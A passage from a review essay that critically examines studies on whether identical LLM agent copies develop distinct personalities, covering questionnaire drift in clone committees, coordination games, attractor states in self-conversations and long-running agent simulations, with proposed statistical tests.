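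A second finding relies more directly on the two-dimensional map. The team measured the variety of messages at each communication range by how far apart they lay on the map, where long distances mean little. Distances between the original embeddings do not have this problem and would be just as easy to measure.

Even the original embeddings mainly capture what a text is about, because Sentence-BERT learned to put sentences with the same meaning close together. They will place a timid agent that writes about a cave closer to a reckless agent that also writes about a cave than to an equally timid agent that writes about treasure. Differences in topic are therefore easy to mistake for differences in personality, especially when each group of agents has invented its own setting.

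An experimenter could separate writing style from subject matter by giving every agent the same subject. Each of the ten agents could describe an empty room 50 times. The experimenter would then train a simple classifier on half of the descriptions and have it predict which agent wrote each of the others. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. A much higher rate would show that the agents' writing is distinguishable, provided that the experimenter had first removed names, coordinates and any mentions of caves.

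### A better set of tests

An experimenter can save a software agent and test a copy, which is impossible with a human subject. The questions never enter the original's memory, so the test does not affect the simulation.

The experimenter could save all ten agents at steps 50, 75 and 100 and give each copy the questionnaire in five wordings, with the options in both orders. That makes 300 tests, or 27,900 answers if the questionnaire has 93 questions. The model has to score only one letter per answer, so this takes little computation compared with the simulation, which generates up to 768,000 tokens. Averaging over the two option orders removes any fixed preference for a letter. The experimenter could also calculate repeatability across the three steps, which should be based on the scores rather than the personality types.

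Placebo memories would show where the differences come from. The experimenter can give agents unrelated text, and can also swap memories between agents, so that Agent 3's name and position appear with Agent 8's memory. The agent's history produced the scores if they move with the memory, and had little effect if they stay with the name and position. The comparison should also include memories from agents that lived alone for 100 steps, which have the length and style of real memories but contain no social interaction.

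The last part is a behavioral test, with the prediction written down beforehand. For example, the experimenter could start every copy on the same square, two squares from a stranger, and count how often each copy approaches the stranger over 20 trials. Copies with higher extraversion scores should approach more often.

This test needs more agents than the original simulation had. With ten agents, a correlation has to exceed 0.63 to be statistically significant. Around 194 independent agents would be needed for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.20, which is about the highest for broad traits in people. Agents that have talked to one another are not independent. For a correlation of 0.40, the average that Kocielnik and colleagues found for specific questions on the three tasks above, 47 independent agents would be enough. A question about approaching strangers is therefore more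 practical than a general extraversion scale.

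## Controlled experiments on copies of one model

An agent that spends 100 steps in a group meets other agents, but it also writes thousands of words, fills its memory with them, and then retakes a test. Any of this could change its answers. To measure the effect of contact with other agents, an experimenter needs identical copies that do everything else alone. The University of Tokyo team had runs without contact but made little use of them as a control. Zheng and colleagues built their whole study around this comparison.

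### Eight clones, with and without conversation

Each run used eight clones of Alibaba's Qwen3-122B-FP8, which acted as a committee with a budget to divide. In the Greenfield scenario, they had a $10 million community grant to share among five areas, such as education and healthcare. In the Riverton scenario, they had $5 million to prepare a manufacturing and technology firm for AI. In four of the six conditions, each agent also received a private brief with data on the problem. One version of the Greenfield brief stressed education, and the other well-being and green spaces.

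| Condition | Briefs | Between the two tests | Runs per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Same for all | 30 rounds of conversation among all eight | 7 |
| C2 | Two versions | 30 rounds of conversation within two separate groups of four | 8 |
| C3 | None | Same as C2 | 5 |
| C4 | Two versions | Nothing | 5 |
| C5 | None | Nothing | 3 |
| C6 | Two versions | 30 rounds of private writing | 5 |

In each round of conversation, the program paired the agents at random, and each pair exchanged six turns. Before the first round and after the last, every agent took the BFI-10, a personality questionnaire with ten statements to rate from 1 to 5, two for each of the Big Five traits. The statements have nothing to do with budgets. An agent's drift is the total change in its five trait scores, ignoring direction:

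d = Σ |score after − score before|

For example, one Riverton agent's extraversion fell from 3.5 to 2.5 and its agreeableness from 4.0 to 3.5, while its other three scores stayed the same, so its drift was 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5. Zheng and colleagues averaged the drift of the eight agents in each run and compared runs, so eight runs of C2 count as eight observations, not 64.

### How much the answers changed

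The average drift in each condition was as follows (the figures for C3 and C5 follow from the reported differences):

| Condition | Greenfield | Riverton |
|---|---|---|
| C5: no briefs, nothing happened | 1.19 | 0.98 |
| C3: no briefs, conversation | 2.41 | 1.36 |
| C4: briefs, nothing happened | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| C6: briefs, private writing | 1.45 | 1.43 |
| C2: briefs, conversation | 1.68 | 1.63 |

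The main comparison is between C2 and C4, which had the same briefs. Conversation added 0.917 to the drift in Greenfield (p = 0.0008) and 0.912 in Riverton (p = 0.0039). This is about 0.18 points for each of the five traits, on a five-point scale. Each trait score averages two answers, so changing one answer by one point adds 0.5 to the drift. Thirty rounds of conversation had about the same effect as changing two of the ten answers by one point each.

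Agents' scores also changed when nothing happened between the tests. The agents answered the questionnaire at a temperature of 0.7, so the same prompt could give different answers. In Greenfield, only one of the 24 agents in C5 got the same scores twice. In a study that tested agents before and after a simulation but had no control group, this noise would have looked like personal development.

To remove the noise, the team gave the saved agents from C2 and C4 the questionnaire again at temperature zero. The C4 agents had no drift, because their prompts had not changed. The C2 agents still had an average drift of 1.227 in Greenfield and 1.094 in Riverton, which must have come from the text in their prompts.

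The agents in C2 had briefs, however, so the comparison closest to the persona-free Tokyo agents is between C3 and C5. Without briefs, conversation added 1.225 in Greenfield (p = 0.018) and 0.383 in Riverton (p = 0.61). Each p-value is the share of all possible assignments of the eight runs to the two conditions that would give a difference at least as large as the real one. With five runs in one condition and three in the other, there are only 56 possible assignments, so the Greenfield p-value of 1/56, or 0.018, is the smallest this experiment could produce. The Riverton difference could easily be due to chance.

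The briefs may also have reduced the agents' drift. In Greenfield, agents that talked without briefs drifted significantly more than agents that talked with briefs. In Riverton, the agents without briefs drifted slightly less, so the effect may depend on the subject.

### Writing alone

The private-writing condition, C6, is the most informative for Community First. In each round, an agent wrote three texts to itself: one reasoning about the budget, one reconsidering that reasoning from another angle, and one stating its current view. It was told not to address, quote or imagine another person. Each run contained 720 of these texts and 240 memory updates, for as many model calls as in the runs with conversation.

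Agents that wrote alone drifted more than agents that did nothing, by 0.688 in Greenfield and 0.713 in Riverton. Both differences were statistically significant, and they amount to 75% and 78% of the effect of conversation. Having partners added a further 0.230 and 0.200, but neither increase was significant (p = 0.14 and 0.39). Both estimates were positive, however, and with eight runs against five, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of partners. Zheng and colleagues matched the number of texts but not their length, so a difference in the amount of writing could also explain part of the gap.

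Most of the change therefore didn't require a conversation partner. In the Tokyo simulation, the two agents that were alone throughout also changed personality type about as much as the others. The study has no condition in which agents without briefs wrote alone, so it lacks the exact control for persona-free agents.

The size of the effect also depends heavily on the model. The team repeated the comparison of C2 and C4 on other models, with the same number of runs:

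| Model | Added drift, Greenfield | Added drift, Riverton |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.645 | 1.289 |
| Seed-2.0-mini | 0.631 | 0.836 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.533 | 1.125 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.112 | 0.003 |

Thirty rounds of conversation made almost no difference for GPT-4.1-mini. A fifth model, GLM-4.7-Flash, answered so erratically that giving it the same prompt twice produced a drift of 4.85, close to the 5.67 expected from random answers, so its results can't show whether conversation had an effect.

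### Whether the clones became different from one another

Drift also includes changes that all eight agents share, which don't make them any less alike. Some of the change in this study was shared. Compared with agents that did nothing, agents that talked in Greenfield became more extraverted (by 0.302) and more neurotic (by 0.358), and the run average moved in that direction in all eight runs. In Riverton, they became less agreeable (by 0.263) and less open (by 0.362). The run average moved in that direction in eight runs for agreeableness and seven for openness.

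The retest at temperature zero allows an estimate of how much of the drift was shared. In Greenfield, extraversion rose by an average of 0.344 and neuroticism by 0.398. If the agents had moved in random directions, these averages would have been near zero. Together they come to 0.742 out of a total drift of 1.227, so net movement on these two traits accounts for at least 60% of the total. The same calculation for Riverton gives at least 49%. The rest may include individual differences, but also differences between the two briefs and between runs.

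Zheng and colleagues also report that the variance of drift with conversation was 0.47 times as large as without it in Greenfield, and 4.11 times as large in Riverton. The published run averages reproduce both figures, so the ratios compare whole runs and don't show whether agents within a population grew more or less alike. In Riverton, some populations changed much more than others. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* argues that variation between runs is part of what a simulation study has to describe.

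The standard deviation of drift among agents in the same run, calculated from other figures in the study's appendix, was about 0.98 in Greenfield and 1.11 in Riverton with conversation, and 0.62 and 0.53 without it. Agents that talked varied more in how much they changed. But they also changed about twice as much on average, and quantities that can't fall below zero usually vary more as their average rises. The standard deviation was a smaller share of the average with conversation than without it, at 58% versus 82% in Greenfield and 68% versus 75% in Riverton.

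Even this only concerns the amount of change. Two agents with a drift of 1 may have become more or less alike, depending on which way each one moved. Showing individuality would require comparing how far apart the eight personality profiles in a run were before and after, which the paper does not report. The team has published the raw answers, so anyone could calculate it.

A measure of vocabulary gives a better idea of how partners affected the agents. Every five rounds, the program prompted the agents for their views on the budget. The team took the average word overlap between agents in the same group of four and subtracted the overlap between agents in different groups. Among clones without briefs, this difference rose from 0.027 to 0.109 in Greenfield between rounds 5 and 30, and from 0.019 to 0.061 in Riverton. It stayed flat or fell among solitary writers, whom the team divided into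 the same two sets of four for comparison.

Two groups of identical agents had begun to develop separate vocabularies, like the cave group and the treasure group on the Tokyo grid. Agents without briefs also predicted their own group's budgets better than the other group's, which suggests that the groups had settled on somewhat different budgets. In both cases, the groups diverged as the agents within each became more alike.

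### How many observations eight clones are worth

The intraclass correlations that Zheng and colleagues report make it possible to check their claim that clones that have talked count as one observation. The correlation, ρ, is the share of the variance in drift that lies between runs, and it is high when agents in the same run change by similar amounts. For m agents per run, the design effect is

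1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of agents by the design effect gives the effective number of independent observations. A run with eight agents therefore counts as one observation when ρ is 1, because the design effect is 8, and as eight observations when ρ is 0, because the design effect is 1.

| Scenario | Condition | ρ | Design effect | Agents | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenfield | C2, conversation | −0.079 | 1 | 64 | 64 |
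| Greenfield | C4, nothing | 0.129 | 1.9 | 40 | 21 |
| Riverton | C2, conversation | 0.034 | 1.2 | 64 | 52 |
| Riverton | C4, nothing | 0.043 | 1.3 | 40 | 31 |

The largest design effect, 1 + 7 × 0.129 ≈ 1.9, comes from agents that never interacted. They could not have influenced each other, so the correlation (ρ = 0.129) is probably noise. With five runs of eight agents, an estimate of ρ has a standard error of about 0.09 even when the true value is zero. Among agents that did talk, ρ was close to zero.

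These values are also small compared with those for repeated judgments by the same model. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models judged each answer ten times. On one benchmark, the intraclass correlation was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgments provided only as much information as one or two independent judgments.

Treating each population as one observation is still sound, because agents that exchange messages can affect each other's results in ways that this one score doesn't capture, as the shared vocabularies suggest. But this is a precaution based on how the experiment works. The measurements show that conversation changes the average agent, but they don't show that agents in a run become statistically dependent.

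### Copies against mixed groups

Zheng and colleagues relied on a questionnaire, a method open to doubt. *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (El Kandoussi, 2026) examined what agents did in conversation. In most of the 208 runs, a group of agents planned a food delivery app with a budget of €50,000. The system prompt contained only the agent's nickname, such as "Agent-A", and the names of the others.

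Two language models from other companies read all 13,786 messages and marked five behaviors: short filler such as "Got it", comments on the conversation itself, giving a task to another named agent, naming at least two specific technologies, and agreeing with a named agent. A behavior counted only if both models marked it. Each agent's profile was how often it showed each of the five behaviors. El Kandoussi compared profiles by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two agents show the behaviors in the same proportions and 0 when they have none in common.

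Agents with different weights differed much more than copies of one model did. The average similarity was 0.56 in groups of seven different models and 0.85 in groups of eight copies of Llama 3.3 70B. Unlike the groups of copies, the mixed groups also included a discontinued model that posted only error notices, but the gap is large and the uncertainty ranges don't overlap.

To judge whether the copies developed individuality, we need to compare the 0.85 similarity with what chance would produce. Each agent wrote about 11 messages, so even agents with identical tendencies would get somewhat different profiles. If every copy named technologies in 40% of its messages, assigned tasks in 20%, and showed each of the other three behaviors in 10%, the average similarity would be roughly 0.8. The real rates may differ from these invented ones, but 0.85 is about what we should expect from copies with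 no roles. Shuffling the messages among the copies within each run and recalculating the similarity would give a fairer baseline.

If a different copy took charge in each run, averaging the profiles over 21 runs could have hidden these roles by making the copies look alike. El Kandoussi does not state whether the profiles were averaged first, but the statistics suggest that similarity was calculated separately for each run. The reported effect size is r = Z/√N, where Z is the test statistic and N the number of observations. If N is 42, the total number of runs in the two series, then r = 0.70 gives Z = 4.5 and p = 6 × 10⁻⁶, which matches the published value. If so, a copy that took charge in any one run would have lowered that run's similarity score.

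Another series tested agents in isolation. Only 4.2% of their messages showed any of the five behaviors, compared with 64.3% in mixed groups. El Kandoussi takes this as confirmation that the differences emerge from interaction. For most of the behaviors, that is close to true by definition, because an agent on its own has no other agent to give a task to or agree with, and no group conversation to comment on. Only naming technologies makes equal sense for a solitary agent. It fell from 39% to 4%, so being in a group clearly affected how agents wrote. But the isolated agents were the different models used in the mixed groups, and no series tested copies of one model in isolation.

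When the system prompt was empty, the seven different models had neither a name nor a list of other agents, and their similarity was 0.89, about the same as that of copies given both. Removing only the name or only the list made no significant difference. Different weights were evidently not enough to produce different behavior in this task, and the models seem to have also needed some indication of who they were or who else was there.

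### Copies that gain from being different

None of these agents had a reason to differ from the others. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues asked 16 models to do simple tasks, such as naming a city, and rewarded an answer only if it differed from that of another copy of the same model. Two copies still gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for pairs of people. When the researchers rewarded matching answers instead, copies agreed 72% of the time and pairs of people 31%.

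The copies' written reasoning often showed that they understood the task and were looking for an obscure answer, but they tended to pick the same one. Raising the temperature helped, though people still did better. Telling a model that it faced an identical copy made little difference on average.

Smaller models had similar results in games with payoffs. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told each player that the others ran on the same model. In games that reward players for choosing differently, several open models scored below −0.5 on a scale where −1 is the worst possible outcome and 0 is what uncoordinated players should achieve. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in such games, probably because its copies found some cue that distinguished the two players.

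Copies with different labels may still act alike unless they are told how to use the labels. In *Theory of Scene* (2026), Yuan, Fang and colleagues had two copies collect eight colored balls without communicating. If both chose the same ball, neither got it. At temperature zero, the copies never finished the task, even when one was labeled "Leader" and the other "Follower". They chose the same ball, collided, changed their choices in the same way and collided again. When the prompt told them to work out a division of labor from the scene and take the part belonging to their label, they succeeded in 99.6% of episodes on DivvyBench, the team's own set of similar target-choosing tasks.

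### Stable differences in a guessing game

Those experiments gave copies little chance to develop separate histories. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) used a game in which each agent's history could make it different from the others. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 each guessed a number from 0 to 50, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. After each round, every agent learned only whether the total was too high or too low. The agents exchanged no messages and did not know how many others there were.

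When ten agents all guess the same whole number, their guesses add up to a multiple of ten. If the target is 143 and everyone guesses 14, the total of 140 is too low. If everyone then guesses 15, the total of 150 is too high. Identical agents will go back and forth like this forever. To hit 143, some agents have to guess higher than others, for example three guessing 15 and seven guessing 14.

Riedl ran 200 groups of agents in each of three conditions: no personas, personas, and personas with an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. For each group, Riedl tested statistically whether some agents consistently guessed higher than others or changed their guesses at different rates. Such differences appeared in many groups, more often with personas, and most often with personas and the instruction. Riedl concludes that without personas, the differences came only from noise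 and temporary drift, and that personas gave the agents stable identities.

The results for four other models make this conclusion less certain. The table gives the share of groups in which the test found significant differences between agents, out of 100 groups per condition:

| Model | No personas | Personas | Personas and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 92% | 80% |
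| Llama 3.1 70B | 68% | 77% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 64% | 77% | 86% |
| Qwen3 235B | 89% | 94% | 97% |

If the agents in every group were interchangeable, the test should find differences in no more than about 10% of groups. It found them in 64% to 89% of groups without personas, and adding personas raised the share by only 5 to 13 percentage points. On these figures, most of the detectable differentiation did not require personas.

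The prompts suggest that chance and memory were enough to make the agents differ, without any conversation. Each prompt listed the agent's own earlier guesses and the feedback on them, and told the agent to search by halving the remaining range. At a temperature of 1, two agents may guess 12 and 14 in an early round. Both learn that the total was too low, so the first now looks above 12 and the second above 14. Because of that one random draw, the second agent may keep guessing higher than the first for the rest of the game.

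This may not be a stable identity. The statistical test assumes that, once each agent's typical level and trend are accounted for, its remaining errors are independent from round to round. Guesses that start from the previous guess violate that assumption. An agent whose guesses wander slowly will have a different average from the others over a short game even if it has no lasting tendency, so the test will report a difference too often. That would fit Riedl's description of temporary drift. An appendix offers evidence of persistent identities, but only for the three conditions together, so it can't show whether agents without personas had them.

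A second game would help separate the two. If the agents kept their memories but had a new target, an agent with a real tendency to guess high should guess high again.

### A proposed test, and a simulation without a language model

*Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* describes an experiment that would address Community First more directly. Five identical language-model agents would live together for at least 500 steps, with five isolated agents as a control. The paper reports no results for this experiment.

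The paper reports a numerical simulation that does not use a language model. Five agents switch among four states (calm, alert, impulsive and pessimistic), and a state becomes more likely if it suits an agent's recent experience. Over 30 runs of 600 steps each, the agents settled into an average of 2.8 different dominant states per group. In the control runs, where experience did not affect the probabilities, no agent developed a dominant state.

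The simulation shows that random experience and self-reinforcement can make identical agents different. But each agent had its own random sequence of experiences, and the other agents' actions did not affect which state it settled into, so the agents would have diverged just as much if each had been run alone.

The researcher then gave the resulting profiles to a DeepSeek language model and had it answer interview questions as each agent in turn. The interviews shared fewer words when the profiles came from agents that had diverged (an average overlap of 0.27, against 0.39 for the controls). By then the agents had personas, because each prompt stated the agent's dominant disposition and its scores for cooperation, risk-taking and expressiveness.

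## Whether differences last in long and repeated runs

Most of the experiments with clones lasted 100 steps or fewer, and the longer bar simulation did not compare the same agents early and late. A difference that appears in a short run may fade, so a study should first check whether differences persist until the end of a long run, and then whether they recur when the experimenter repeats the run. Recurrence can also be evidence against individuality, because a habit that every agent acquires in every run comes from the model.

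### A thousand rounds of conversation

Some of the researchers behind the "cocktail party" simulation later studied much longer conversations. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had three copies of one model talk for 1,000 rounds. They did this three times with each of five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The prompt gave each agent a name, listed the other two, described an infinite space without rules, and invited the agent to do whatever it wanted. It also included recent messages and older ones retrieved from storage.

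Kong and colleagues divided each run into blocks of ten rounds and converted all the text in each block into one embedding. They measured how far each block was from the first, on a scale where 0 means the same direction in the embedding space and 1 means no similarity. The distance rose early in the run and then leveled off, growing by a statistically insignificant 0.001 per 100 rounds in the second half. Over the last 500 rounds, it averaged only 0.192. They call this pattern semantic collapse.

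Meanwhile, the agents' vocabulary kept growing, to an average of 3,572 different words by round 500. Most of this growth is expected, because a longer text nearly always contains more different words. Drawing the same number of words at random, in the same proportions, would give 3,382. The agents clearly exceeded chance only later, introducing 0.70 new words per 100 in the last 200 rounds, about twice the expected rate.

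The term "collapse" implies that the conversations started out varied and then narrowed, but the evidence for this is weaker. Distance from the first block measures how far a conversation has moved, not how varied it is. The team measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct meanings a stretch of text contains relative to its length. The score fell by 0.020 between the early and late parts of the runs. In a separate comparison, human discussions on Reddit scored 0.313 higher than models' discussions of the same topics. The two analyses divided the text differently, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that the models' conversations were narrow almost from the start.

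Kong and colleagues tried 13 kinds of intervention, such as removing the memory, adding agents, mixing different models and changing the temperature, but none reliably restored variety. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased the vocabulary of one model, Phi-4, about 36-fold, but much of the text became gibberish and the distance from the first block fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Training a model to produce more diverse output made runs differ more from one another, but only because each run repeated its own nonsense. A single agent that read only its own earlier text also leveled off, so conversation between copies was not necessary for the effect.

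These results describe whole conversations, because each embedding combines the text of all three agents. The agents could therefore have differed from one another throughout. If an optimist, a skeptic and a storyteller discussed one subject for 1,000 rounds, the distance from the first block would stay small. In one intervention, the researchers gave the three agents detailed biographies of the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher Deborah Mayo. These agents presumably contributed different things to the conversation, but the measure did not rise. A low score is therefore weak evidence about whether clones are alike.

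A method from another part of the study could settle this. The team trained a simple classifier to recognize which of the five models had written a text. In the 1,000-round runs, it gave the correct model an average probability of between 0.72 and 0.99, compared with 0.20 for guessing. An experimenter could use the same kind of classifier to tell apart the three clones in one run, as in the empty-room test suggested earlier. Training it on rounds 1 to 500 and testing it on rounds 501 to 1,000 would show whether their differences lasted. The team reports no such test.

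The runs showed lasting differences in content. An algorithm sorted the blocks from each model's three runs into clusters by content, without using run labels. The clusters matched the runs much better than they matched the early, middle and late stages, and a conversation usually stayed in one cluster for long stretches. The two main groups on the Tokyo grid similarly kept their themes of caves and treasure. The differences between clusters were small, with an average distance of 0.162 between their centers.

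Phi-4 runs differed even at temperature zero, with an average distance of 0.45 between them. Kong and colleagues attribute this to the names, which the program reassigned in each run, but the random speaking order may also have contributed.

### Copies that drift toward the same themes

Some models return to the same subject in nearly every conversation between two copies. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude 4, a safety report published with the model, describes conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 given prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of them, the copies quickly turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then moved on to effusive gratitude and, by turn 30, usually to spiritual or poetic language, emojis or near silence. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor is a state that a system tends toward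 from many starting points.

The repetition across conversations is strong evidence of a shared tendency. In 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the word "consciousness" appeared in every one, an average of 96 times per conversation, and "eternal" appeared in all but one. In *Claude Finds God*, an interview in Asterisk magazine, a speaker who read the transcripts recalls that they followed a very similar pattern but differed in flavor and in exactly where they ended up.

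Anthropic's emoji counts show how large such differences could be. The spiral emoji appeared an average of 15 times per conversation, but only 16.5% of conversations contained it, and one contained it 2,725 times. That conversation accounts for about 90% of the spiral emojis counted. The two copies in it had evidently fallen into a habit that hardly any other pair shared, although they had reached it in the usual way.

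The length of the conversation also mattered. When the copies could end it at any time, they did so after about seven turns, typically after the philosophy and gratitude but before the spiritual stage. An experimenter who studied only these short conversations would usually have missed that stage and described the model's character differently.

The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Claude Bliss Attractor* attributes the pattern to small biases that accumulate. Suppose a model leans slightly toward spiritual subjects. Its first message hints at them, the copy responds to the hint and adds its own lean, and so on. Because both copies have the same biases, each pushes the other further in the same direction. On this account, talking to a copy exaggerates the character that all copies of the model share and does not give either copy its own.

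Where long conversations drift depends on the model. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a web page that summarizes Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results for seven Claude models, each with 200 conversations of 30 turns between copies of the same model. The most common topic was consciousness for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72% of conversations) but uncertainty for Mythos Preview (about 50%). The blissful endings of earlier models disappeared from version 4.5 onward. About two-thirds of Sonnet 4.6 conversations dwindled to single emojis, while 55% of Mythos Preview conversations ended in a coherent but circular discussion of why the copies couldn't stop.

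In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) looked for the same pattern in models from different companies. They had two copies of each model debate 20 controversial topics, one arguing in favor and one against, for 20 turns per topic. On a map of the embeddings, the debates began in a shared region and then moved toward a different region for each model. The same happened when both copies had the neutral role of "discussant", and when they repeated some debates three times.

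Their main statistic is less convincing. It divides the average squared distance between a model's final messages and those of the nearest other model by the spread of the model's own final messages:

S = average squared distance to the nearest other model / own average squared spread

S can never fall below 1, because the average squared distance between two sets of points always includes the spread of both sets. Ko and Geiping treat values above 1 as evidence that the models end up in separate regions, and all eight models had values from 1.50 to 4.08. But two models whose messages ended up in the same region, with equal spread, would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that. The repeated debates are better evidence, and so is the classifier of Kong and colleagues, which could still tell models apart after 1,000 rounds.

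### Agents left alone without a task

Agents also show their model's tendencies when they run alone. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran single agents whose prompt said they had no task and could do what they wanted. Each agent worked in ten cycles, and its final output from one cycle became a note to itself for the next. It could also store memories and message a human operator, who gave only brief answers.

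Szeider ran each of six models three times and sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. Some agents gave themselves a project, such as designing an algorithm based on ant colonies. Others experimented on their own behavior, for example by predicting what they would do in the next cycle. The rest wrote philosophy about their own nature.

| Model | Projects | Self-experiments | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
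| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Three of the six models each followed one pattern in all of their runs. If each run's pattern had been drawn at random, at the overall rates in the table, there would have been about a 3% chance of three or more models doing this. The differences between models are therefore probably real, but sorting the runs into patterns required judgment, and Szeider does not report that anyone else repeated it.

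Runs of the same model still differed in content. One GPT-5 agent designed and revised artifacts, and another built a system for managing personal knowledge. These two agents had much in common compared with agents running other models, but an observer who saw only the two of them might have thought they had different personalities.

Grok is the exception, because its three agents took three different directions without any contact with other agents. Szeider ran Grok at temperature zero, so some small difference must have set the agents apart. It may have come from the operator's answers, or from the commercial service, since such services don't always reproduce their output exactly even at that setting. Each agent's own notes could then have kept it on its course. The Tokyo team attributed this kind of divergence to social interaction, although three Grok runs of ten cycles each are a small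 sample.

### Six agents over twelve weeks

The longest study of differences between agents is *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes all three people who wrote the Tokyo grid study. *OpenLife* ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks, until mid-June 2026. The agents had no assigned task except to keep themselves going on a limited budget. They could publish work online and talk to each other and to people on the chat platform Discord.

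To see whether the agents became distinguishable, the team converted their texts into embeddings and calculated a silhouette score. For each text, let *a* be its average distance from the same agent's other texts, and *b* its average distance from the texts of the most similar other agent. The score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The score runs from −1 to 1. If a text is 0.30 away from the same agent's other texts and 0.40 away from the nearest other agent's, its score is (0.40 − 0.30)/0.40 = 0.25. An average near zero means that an agent's texts are no closer to one another than to another agent's.

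The team averaged the score over successive six-day periods. In text that agents wrote without having received a message, the score was near zero in early April, peaked in mid-May and stayed well above its starting level through June. In Discord conversations, it stayed near zero throughout. The Tokyo team had likewise found that memories were more distinct than messages on the grid, but it judged this by looking at a map instead of calculating a score.

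The score covers one six-day period at a time, so it can't show whether differences last. The team could test this by checking whether an agent's June texts are closer to its own May texts than to the other agents' May texts. Masumori and colleagues caution that the score reflects each agent's concerns and actions, not a stable personality.

The causes are harder to identify, because the agents were not clones:

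| Agent | Model |
|---|---|
| sami, uro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| liv, ne | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| me | GPT-5.4 |
| nyx | Gemma 4 26B |

The models differed from the first day, so their differences can't explain the rise in the score on their own. But they could explain it together with a prompt change that gave the agents more freedom in what they wrote. Until late April, the prompt framed each agent as a personal assistant without independent goals. The team then removed this text and described the agents as artificial life living in the real world. Without the assistant role, each model may simply have drifted toward the subjects it tends to write about, as happened in the conversations between copies.

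During the run, the team also merged each agent's chat sessions into one record, introduced a $15 daily allowance in May, and added new tools and processes, often at the agents' request. The paper describes the work as a proof of concept, not a controlled experiment.

The agents also wrote files about who they were and how they should act, and the program put these files into the prompt each time it woke them. The first agent chose the name "sami" and rewrote its file around a greeting to the next self to wake up. Such a file functions as a persona that the agent writes for itself. Lasting differences between clones have to be stored as text, but this software was built to preserve whatever self-description an agent wrote.

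The team reports the score only for all six agents together, but scoring each pair in the existing data would partly show how much the differences depend on the models. Two of the 15 pairs, sami with uro and liv with ne, share a model. If sami's texts are as easy to tell apart from uro's as from liv's, then histories and identity files are enough to make copies of one model distinct. If sami's and uro's texts are nearly indistinguishable, most of the reported individuality is the difference between Claude, Gemini and the other models.

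There is some anecdotal evidence that the two Claude agents diverged. Without being told to, sami wrote essays and published a collection of them, while uro composed more than a thousand pieces of music. The two were copies of one model, yet they kept up different occupations over a long time. But this is only one pair, and an embedding would separate an essayist from a composer even if they had the same temperament.

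In shared Discord conversation, the agents were hard to tell apart even though they ran on four different models and had weeks of separate history. Their private output was distinct enough to suggest individuality, but an experimenter who read only the chat would have concluded that they had none.

### The same world ten times

OpenLife is a single run that nobody can repeat. The best example of repetition is *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) put 50 agents in a world with three social media platforms and no task, and ran it ten times from the same starting conditions. The agents had assigned personas, so the study is useful here for its methods but can't show that character arises spontaneously.

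At first, nearly all the agents were in contact with one another. Contact then narrowed, in every run, to a small number of lasting pairs, which the researchers defined as pairs in contact for at least seven hours in a row. An average of 81 out of 1,225 possible pairs qualified per run. To find out whether the same pairs formed again, the researchers counted how many lasted in several runs and compared the counts with two estimates of chance:

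| Lasting pair in at least | Observed | Expected if all pairs are equally likely | Expected given each agent's number of partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 runs | 174 | 168 | 189 |
| 3 of 10 runs | 56 | 30 | 53 |
| 4 of 10 runs | 23 | 3.5 | 12 |
| 5 of 10 runs | 6 | 0.3 | 2.2 |

The last column matters because some agents have more partners than others, and two agents that each have many partners in every run will often end up together by chance. To account for this, the researchers shuffled partners within each run while keeping each agent's number of partners the same. Recurrence in four or more runs was more than six times the cruder estimate of chance and about twice the shuffled estimate, which was still a statistically significant difference.

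Most pairs did not recur. Of the 544 different pairs that lasted in at least one run, only 23 lasted in four or more, so who befriended whom in a single run was mostly a matter of chance. Group-level measures were more stable. For 32 of 37, the standard deviation across runs was less than 71% of the mean, which was the researchers' fairly lenient criterion. Whether particular pairs recurred also depended on the model. In ten runs with Llama 4 Scout, 11 pairs lasted in three or more runs, compared with the 21 expected from how many partners each agent had.

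The same kind of count would work for clones. In this world, recurrence is a sign that the agents' personas matter, but for agents without personas it would suggest that the name or position matters. Suppose an experimenter runs ten clones ten times and notes which agent stands still most in each run. If chance decides, some agent will come first in four or more runs about 13% of the time, but in five or more only about 2% of the time. An agent that came first in five runs would probably owe its habit to something it started with, such as its name or position. Individuality that comes from history should persist throughout each run but appear in a different agent each time.

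### Swapping memories

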